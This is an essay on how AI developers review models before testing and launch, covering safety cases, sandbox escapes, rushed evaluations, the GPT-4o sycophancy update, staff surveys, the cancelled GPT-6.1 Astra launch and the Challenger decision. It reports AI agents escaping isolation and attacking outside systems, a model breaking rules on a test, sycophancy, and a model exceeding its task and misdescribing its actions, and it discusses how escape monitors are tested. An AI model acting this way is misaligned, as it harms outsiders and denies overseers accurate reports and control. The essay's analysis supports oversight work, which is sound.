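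### A safety case before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the kind of written argument that Google DeepMind requires before general release. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI proposes using them earlier, during training.

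For Heron's hacking test, the main claim might be that Heron will not affect any computer outside the test. The company could support this by arguing that Heron has no route to the internet, that a monitor will stop Heron if it finds one, and that staff can end the run within a minute. The company would need evidence for each of these points, such as the results of staged escapes.

Suppose the monitor catches all 20 staged escapes. A monitor that misses 14% of escapes would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. If it caught 100 out of 100, the company could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3%. Even then, Heron might escape in a way the staff hadn't staged.

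A safety case would have helped OpenAI on 7 July if it had required someone to defend the restart. The repairs were evidence that the known routes were closed, but not that the agents could not get out. A reviewer might have noticed the difference, and could have asked what would happen if there was an unknown flaw, even though she couldn't have predicted what it was.

The weakness of a safety case is that somebody writes it to show that a system is safe. Kunda's research suggests that someone who wants to reach that conclusion will search for reasons to support it. A long document has room for many of them. A company could ask a second person to write the best case against starting the test run, and give both documents together to whoever decides.

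OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard for AI to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it.

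By 18 November, OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But a review at the end of the research stage can't prevent an accident during it, so the safety case for a training run or hacking test has to come before the run or test starts. OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage.

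### Questions to answer before a test starts

The person who approves a test should have written answers to these questions. Several of the questions draw on practices Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow.

- What could the model reach if the isolation failed? The answer should include any service it shares with other runs, even one that has no direct connection to the internet.
- Who has tried to get out? Anthropic recommends asking the model itself to look for an escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and to stop and report if it finds one. Someone should also confirm the setup before every evaluation, since a later change can open a connection that was closed last month.
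- Can the model complete every task? If Heron's target is offline, Heron may look for another one. The team should solve each task itself or remove it.
- Has anyone told the model what it may not do? Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open.
- What went wrong in earlier runs? Somebody who isn't waiting for the results should read the old alerts and decide whether the team has dealt with them.
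- What happens if the system is more capable than expected? Heron's team may expect it to solve 15 of the 50 tasks, but they should build the isolation for a model that could solve all 50. They could begin with ten supervised runs and continue only if Heron does nothing that their safeguards weren't built to handle. Earlier tests may not be much of a guide. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing staff access to a model after it failed in ways that its evaluations had not captured.
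- How would outsiders find out that the test had harmed them? They may not notice it themselves, so the company needs to keep records and know whom to call.
- Who can stop the run? Heron's company could let the on-call engineer end it at any hour without asking the product lead, and have it end automatically if she doesn't answer an alert within ten minutes. She should practise stopping it before the first real run. Her manager should also promise not to hold a false alarm against her, or she may wait for more evidence while Heron keeps going.

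## Reading test results when a launch date is set

Someone has to decide what test results mean. A launch date can distort that decision before anyone reads the results, because it limits how long the testers can look for problems.

### One week for GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The company invited staff to a launch party before it began testing the model for catastrophic risks. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush those tests, according to the Washington Post. The testers did the work in one week, despite complaints from employees.

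A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing was "squeezed". His team had held dry runs, booked evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company would allow more time in future.

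The safety work extended beyond that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes more than 100 outside testers who probed versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Some of this testing took place after the launch, consistent with the spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work.

OpenAI also planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This was a sensible protection against wishful judgement, because a bad result would have changed which version the company launched without cancelling the launch. But the plan depended on the testers finding the problem within the week.

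A short test tends to make a model look safer than it is. Suppose Heron succeeds at a difficult hacking task on 5% of its attempts. Testers who have time for 100 attempts will almost certainly see it succeed at least once, but those who have time for 10 will see this only about 40% of the time. The other 60% or so of the time, they will accurately report that Heron failed every attempt.

### From months to days

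In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. A person testing o3, which OpenAI released a few days later, blamed demand for the model, saying "they want it out faster" (Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*).

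Former employees had more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to training its models further and testing these customised versions to find out how much help a determined criminal could get from them. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former member of the technical staff also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model, and then released a different version.

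OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

OpenAI's point about automation is partly reasonable, since a computer can do overnight what might take a team weeks. But according to The Decoder, testing customised models takes special datasets, further training and outside experts, which automation is less likely to speed up. Which tests the company left out matters more than how many days it spent testing, and OpenAI didn't resolve that question in its reply.

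Evidence about testing time in 2026 is scarcer and comes mainly from Anthropic. The company wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had fixed problems with its tests "under time pressure". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe the model for biological risks.

The same document contains a trial in which the time available may have affected the result. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus with a model's help, and counted their critical mistakes. It gave a different amount of time in each round:

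| Model | Days allowed | Average critical mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

People made fewer mistakes when they had more days. Opus 4.6 looks slightly less helpful than the model before it, but its users also had one day less, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might explain some of the difference. The missing day probably didn't change the verdict, because Anthropic would have been alarmed only if the average had fallen below 1.8 mistakes, and no model's average was close to that.

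### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers and its users disagreed about an update to GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited the flattery.

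The update did well in most automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and measured their responses. But some in-house experts who tried the model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to decide whether to give more weight to the experts' unease or to the favorable user responses.

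OpenAI went by the users' feedback and completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company had expected, and on Monday OpenAI began to withdraw the update. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was poor evidence against the experts' concerns, because people often like flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in five is sycophantic. Experts feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of others, while users approve of 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of others. If experts feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is sycophantic rises from 20% to about 43%. If users then approve of it, the chance rises to about 49%, assuming the two groups' reactions are otherwise independent. With numbers like these, users' approval in the A/B test should have made OpenAI slightly more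 worried.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the experts' doubts. It disclosed those doubts in its second post, on 2 May.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times and described the internal debate in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Staff called the new version HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test were more likely to return to it each day, which had become an important measure for the product team. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too inclined to keep conversations going. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

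That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but reported only that the tone felt wrong. In that case, whoever approved the launch may have received a vaguer warning than the experts could have given.

It's also hard to say whether wishful thinking affected the decision. People who wanted more daily users had a reason to trust a test that showed more users coming back. But a manager with nothing at stake might also have given users' ratings more weight than a few colleagues' unease.

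OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to return to an older version and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of these people died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't have caused all of these cases.

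After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test looked good. The second promise is more valuable, because the next fault may also be one that nobody has written a test for. But OpenAI did not specify how many experts would have to raise concerns to stop a launch.

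The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Sometimes no test can settle a question, and a company has to rely on people's opinions. This happened to Anthropic with its threshold for automating AI research. Until February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

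By November 2025, Anthropic's automated tests were becoming too easy for the company to rule out that a model could do the whole job. Claude Opus 4.5 scored roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer clear a model on tests alone, so it also surveyed 18 staff members who were among the heaviest users of Opus 4.5 for coding. None of them thought the model could do the whole job, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025).

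Three months later Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Opus 4.6, this time deliberately including people who were not heavy users. Heavy users know a model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic also relied more on this survey than on the earlier one, writing that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and that its decision rested mainly on the survey.

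The main question was whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out long tasks). Eleven participants said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already serve as one.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

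Anthropic had a reason to check these five answers, since several of the respondents seemed to have contradicted themselves. One contradiction was saying that the model could replace a researcher while doubting that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" might also have misunderstood the question, or changed their minds if a colleague had asked them to reconsider. Because Anthropic followed up only with the five, the number who thought the model could replace a researcher could fall but not rise.

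METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this selective follow-up, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think this had happened, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five never directly said the model was below the threshold. Fifteen people ended up below 50%, and one did not clearly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report.

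METR's more serious objection was to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 participants had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% risk is substantial.

The sample was also small. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still say yes, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic didn't claim that its sample was random.

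The survey may also have encouraged a particular answer. METR reported that the survey's title referred to the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and that a heading above the main question mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both problems minor. Its own experiments with software developers also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

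Even so, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic did not have this evidence before the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi also thought the release was correct but said Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

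Anthropic did reduce its own incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. If a model crossed it, the company would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for any model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, so concluding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it would have created little extra work. The company published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, shortly after the launch, so outsiders could not use it to judge the decision beforehand.

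Anthropic relied more on comparisons between models in its later system cards. In June, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Such comparisons are easier to check than a survey, but they depend on the judgement about Mythos 5. If that judgement was wrong, Anthropic could repeat the mistake with the models it compares to Mythos 5.

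The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives Anthropic's examples of how the model fell short of human researchers, such as by making things up or ignoring corrections. The examples give critics something specific to dispute. But the company chose them, and a model can make foolish mistakes and still do most of a job.

### Models that help to test themselves

A company short of time can use an AI model to help with testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model has no financial stake in its release, but Anthropic warned that one with harmful goals could interfere with its own tests. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence of such goals. It also warned that staff in a hurry might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

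Both problems can occur even if the model isn't scheming. If Opus 4.6 misunderstood a task while attempting it, it could misunderstand it again while checking the answer. A model could also share its developer's blind spots, as GPT-4o learned to flatter people partly from ratings that rewarded flattery.

Models can still be useful raters. Anthropic had Claude compare different models' results across its tests of AI research, which revealed several grading faults. Claude also found that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of a programming test. Human reviewers had caught similar behaviour in the previous model by reading its work. Anthropic argued that the grading faults did not affect its overall conclusion, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score.

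A company that uses a model as a rater could give it work with known mistakes to see whether it catches them, as it might do with human reviewers. People could also recheck a random sample of the model's ratings, including the reassuring ones.

### How small biases add up

An illustrative calculation shows how much these habits could matter. Suppose a test gives Heron a danger score, and the company will release it if the score is below a set bar. The test's errors are normally distributed around the true score, with a standard deviation of 1. Heron's true score is 1 above the bar, so it is unsafe. A neutral assessor who runs the test once will still clear it 15.9% of the time.

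Another assessor lowers each reading by half a standard deviation, perhaps because she sincerely thinks the test was unrealistically harsh. She will clear Heron 30.9% of the time.

A third assessor takes the readings at face value but repeats the test when he doesn't like the result. He stops at the first score below the bar or after three runs. Heron will score above the bar in all three runs 59.6% of the time, so he will clear Heron the other 40.4% of the time. If he also shades his readings as his colleague does, he will clear Heron 66.9% of the time, more than four times as often as the neutral assessor.

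The table also includes some better methods and shows how often each would hold back a safe model whose true score is 1 below the bar.

| Method | Clears the unsafe model | Holds back the safe model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run, read neutrally | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| One run, shaded | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Up to three runs, stopping at the first pass | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| Up to three runs, stopping at the first pass, all shaded | 66.9% | 0.03% |
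| Three runs, averaged | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Runs until two give the same verdict | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Three runs, using only the highest score | 0.4% | 40.4% |

These biases could be hard to notice because they also prevent needless delays. If most of a company's models are safe, an assessor who interprets results too favorably and reruns tests that go badly will usually be right that a model is safe, and his colleagues may consider him a good judge.

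The calculation assumes that the errors in different runs are independent, but runs can share an error. For example, if the test software lacks a tool that Heron needs, every score may be too low. If all three runs had exactly the same error, repeating the test until Heron passed would clear it 15.9% of the time, the same as a single run, and averaging the runs wouldn't reduce the error. In real tests, the errors are probably partly shared.

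### Making the reading fairer

The company should fix the number of runs and the rule for combining their scores before testing starts. Averaging three runs, rather than relying on one, makes it much less likely to clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. For the most dangerous abilities, it could use only the highest score, as Anthropic usually does when testing a model's ability to do AI research, and accept that it will hold back safe models more often.

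A fixed number of runs doesn't stop people from interpreting the results too favorably. If an assessor took half a standard deviation off the average of three runs, she would still clear the unsafe Heron 19.3% of the time. The company can make this harder with blind reading, where the markers don't know which model produced the results. For example, it could mix Heron's answers with those of an older model and a model known to be dangerous, remove the names, and reveal them only after the markers have finished. If the markers cleared the dangerous model, the company would know the test or the marking was faulty.

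Some commercial comparisons are already done blind. According to Anthropic, the research firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on office work by comparing their output in pairs without showing which model produced it. Safety testers might recognise a model from its style, and whoever approves the release has to know which model it is. But graders don't need to know the launch date, and experts like those at OpenAI could write down their impressions before seeing the A/B results.

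The company should also check welcome results as hard as unwelcome ones, as the research on asymmetric scrutiny suggests. If Anthropic wanted to question the five people who thought Opus 4.6 might replace a researcher, it could have asked all 16 respondents the same questions. In a larger survey, it could question a random sample of the people who gave each answer.

Anthropic has checked some flattering results after publishing them, looking for errors that might have made its models seem better than they were. For example, it used a better method of detecting cheating on a web research test and lowered Opus 4.6's score slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

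Finally, reviewers can record their predictions as probabilities, and someone can later score them for accuracy. METR recommended that Anthropic let staff enter any percentage, or at least add an answer option for chances below 1%. Anthropic's question was about the next three months, so by May 2026 the company could have compared each person's estimate with what had happened.

One common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Dana gives a 5% chance to each of 40 problems, such as outsiders finding a way around Heron's safeguards within 90 days. If eight of them happen, her Brier score is about 0.18. She would have scored 0.16 if she had said 20% each time. The scores differ by only about 0.02, even though her forecasts implied two problems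 and eight happened.

One forecast shows very little about how well Dana forecasts, and a company can't wait for 40 disasters to judge her. It can ask her to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as whether a second team will reproduce a test result or whether users will find a serious fault in the first month. Dana should give her answers before the launch meeting, and the company should keep the original file.

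## When a safety review is overruled, skipped or upheld

Managers can overrule a reviewer who has read the results fairly, or release the system without consulting her. The fullest record of such a decision concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission questioned, under oath, the people who had argued about the launch the night before.

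### The night before *Challenger*

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, which NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and after that flight the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. He feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time.

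The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs two conference calls that evening. After the first, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only "questions and issues". Reinartz was responsible for deciding whether to tell the managers above him, and he chose not to tell them.

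On the second call, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data didn't change the existing case for flying. He later testified that he may also have said a 53-degree limit might keep NASA from launching until April.

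The engineers had limited evidence. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he had no further data to offer. He had been trying to get more since October.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it before or after the private discussion.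 But when the call resumed and Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke up.

The officials with the final say never learned of the argument. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. He did not mention that Thiokol's engineers had doubted whether the boosters would work. Mulloy testified that his own level of management was responsible for the seal issue and had resolved it. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. He told the commission he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

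The commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have decided against it if they had known all the facts. Boisjoly accepted that managers were entitled to overrule an engineer after listening to him, but the top managers never got the chance to listen.

### Who had to prove what

Thiokol normally had to persuade NASA that its rocket was ready to fly, but that night, according to Boisjoly, the engineers had to prove that it was not. Lund, who had changed his recommendation, said the same: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said it took him several days to realise that the roles had changed.

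The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not.

When the evidence is thin, a decision can depend on who has to prove what. Suppose everyone agrees that a launch has a 15% chance of ending in disaster. A manager who wants proof that the risk is below 1% will cancel it, while one who wants proof that disaster is likely will go ahead. The 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited were weaker evidence of safety than they might seem. A rocket that failed on 12% of its flights would still complete 24 in a row about 5% of the time, and none of those flights had taken off with O-rings as cold as *Challenger*'s.

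The same switch could happen at an AI company without anyone noticing. Six crashed tests are a reason to wait if Dana has to show that Heron can't break into protected systems, but they give her no evidence if her manager instead asks her to show that Heron will hurt somebody.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch. A company that changes its criteria at the last minute usually deserves suspicion, mainly because someone may be loosening a rule in order to launch. But Thiokol's engineers wanted to tighten a rule, and a mistake would only have delayed the launch. NASA could have avoided the dispute by deciding beforehand what to do when the weather was colder than on any previous flight. An AI company can likewise decide in advance what to do in conditions that its tests don't cover, such as when a model is connected to a new tool.

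### Did the managers break the rules or follow them?

The commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but failed to fix them or warn senior officials. *POWER TO EXPLORE*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Boisjoly went further in *Ethical Decisions*, calling the managers' private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum".

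The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken NASA's rules to keep to a schedule. For years, engineers and managers had found damage to the seals, analysed it and accepted it. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment and made further damage look normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. By January 1986, NASA ordinarily required a numerical argument for stopping a launch, and the engineers had photographs, a few data points and a strong suspicion. On her reading, people followed NASA's normal rules that night, but those rules had gradually come to allow more damage.

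The Rogers Commission's own evidence supports much of this. The commission found that managers first did not see the danger in the joint's design, then did not fix it, and eventually accepted flying with it. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the seals, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*. Hardy testified that the argument the night before the launch was much like many others he had heard about whether a shuttle was ready.

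Drift doesn't easily explain why Lund and Boisjoly, who knew how these reviews usually went, both thought the usual question had been reversed. Years of waivers may have made the danger look ordinary, and pressure from an important customer may then have made Thiokol's managers give way. Boisjoly believed management was under a lot of pressure, but Mason said NASA's comments hadn't made much difference to him. Both men were speaking after the accident, when managers had a reason to remember the discussion as calm and technical, and engineers had a reason to remember how hard they fought.

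The remedy depends on whether pressure or drift was the main cause. To counter pressure, a company needs reviewers who don't depend on the person who wants the launch. Independent reviewers may not help much against drift, because they could learn to accept the same exceptions as everyone else, so the company would also need someone to count those exceptions. A newcomer who sees that six models in a row failed a test and all got waivers may question whether the test serves a purpose.

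### Google's Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot were already available. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Google had overruled a risk evaluation to release it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023), one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar" and another had written "please do not launch". Staff said Bard's advice on landing a plane would have caused a crash, and some of its answers about scuba diving could have killed people.

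These accounts came from employees and internal messages, not sworn testimony. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled the safety review. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to her reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

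If Gennai's account is right, Google's process resembled the process most AI companies now use, in which reviewers give advice and executives decide. An executive may sometimes be right to reject the advice. In 2023, a reviewer who objected to every chatbot that made things up would have objected to all of them, including some that people found useful.

It is harder to judge whether Google dealt with the objections or just relabelled the launch. It called Bard an "experiment", which warns users to be careful but would not have helped a diver who trusted a wrong answer. The label would have meant more if Google had attached conditions, such as blocking questions about diving until the answers improved. SiliconANGLE described dangerous answers but did not report that anyone was harmed by following them. It argued that companies need to test their products in public for a time to improve them.

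### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had cleared it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

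It's unclear who at OpenAI knew what. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is odd if OpenAI had already advised against it. Perhaps the advice came from more junior staff, or OpenAI knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. If Altman knew about the test, he left out something the directors would have wanted to hear, but he may not have known.

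Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The public record doesn't show why Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that the test carried little risk but mattered because of the precedent it set. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the test as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

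Campbell's point resembles Vaughan's. A company that skips a review will usually cause no serious harm, because most models are not dangerous, and will then find it easier to skip the next one. Suppose one model in 50 would cause serious harm without a review. A company could skip ten reviews and still have about an 82% chance of causing no serious harm. By then, its staff might see the review as a formality.

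Exempting some small tests can be reasonable, since a board that reviews everything may have too little time for the models that matter. But the board should write the exemption itself, before anyone asks for it. Microsoft had a strong reason to think its test was harmless, and it may have been right, but the joint board existed so that Microsoft would not be the only judge.

### Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

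Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026. On 6 May the court saw a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*), and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati said she had sent the model through the board anyway. The *New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati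 Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which adds that Jason Kwon headed the legal department at the time.

Murati's account is better evidence than the anonymous complaints about Bard because she took part in the conversation, gave her name and risked prosecution if she lied. But she was not a neutral witness. She now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her relationship with Altman had broken down by late 2023, when she reportedly sent the directors memos questioning his ability as a manager.

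Her evidence also doesn't show what Altman was thinking. He may have known the statement was false, which would make it deception, or he may have honestly misunderstood the lawyers. He may also have mistaken a remark for permission because he wanted the release, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning might predict. Murati's "no" is compatible with all three explanations, though she also testified that he had not always been candid with her.

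Musk had his own reasons to make this conversation public, since he was the plaintiff and runs a rival AI company, xAI. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but he could still have gained if the case discredited a competitor.

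Altman answered by attacking Musk's motives. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted that control to pass to his children. Even if all of that is true, it has no bearing on what Altman told Murati about the legal department. The lawsuit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so a verdict for either side would not have settled what he told her.

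Murati doubted the exemption, so she had the model reviewed. She didn't have to prove anything about Altman's state of mind to do so. A company could make this easier by recognising an exemption only when its lawyers send it to the safety board in writing, so that nobody has to decide whether to take the chief executive's word for it.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests. The company had planned to release it in October to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 28 September and that OpenAI then confirmed it to Reuters.

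Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

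The model had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Such a trade-off might arise because a model that persists with a difficult task may also persist when it reaches the limits of what it is allowed to do. A product team could see the same persistence as making the model more useful.

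OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and it was competing with Anthropic for business customers. But it also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, another of its agents had got into an Australian health database, and Altman had just joined Amodei in calling for slower development. If OpenAI had released a model it knew was more deceptive than the last one, and that model had then done something similar, the company would have found it very hard to defend itself.

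The case is good evidence that test results can change OpenAI's plans, but weaker evidence that its safety staff can stop a launch the chief executive wants. No published account describes anyone at OpenAI arguing for the release. Perhaps the leadership agreed with the safety team at once, in which case nobody tested the team's authority.

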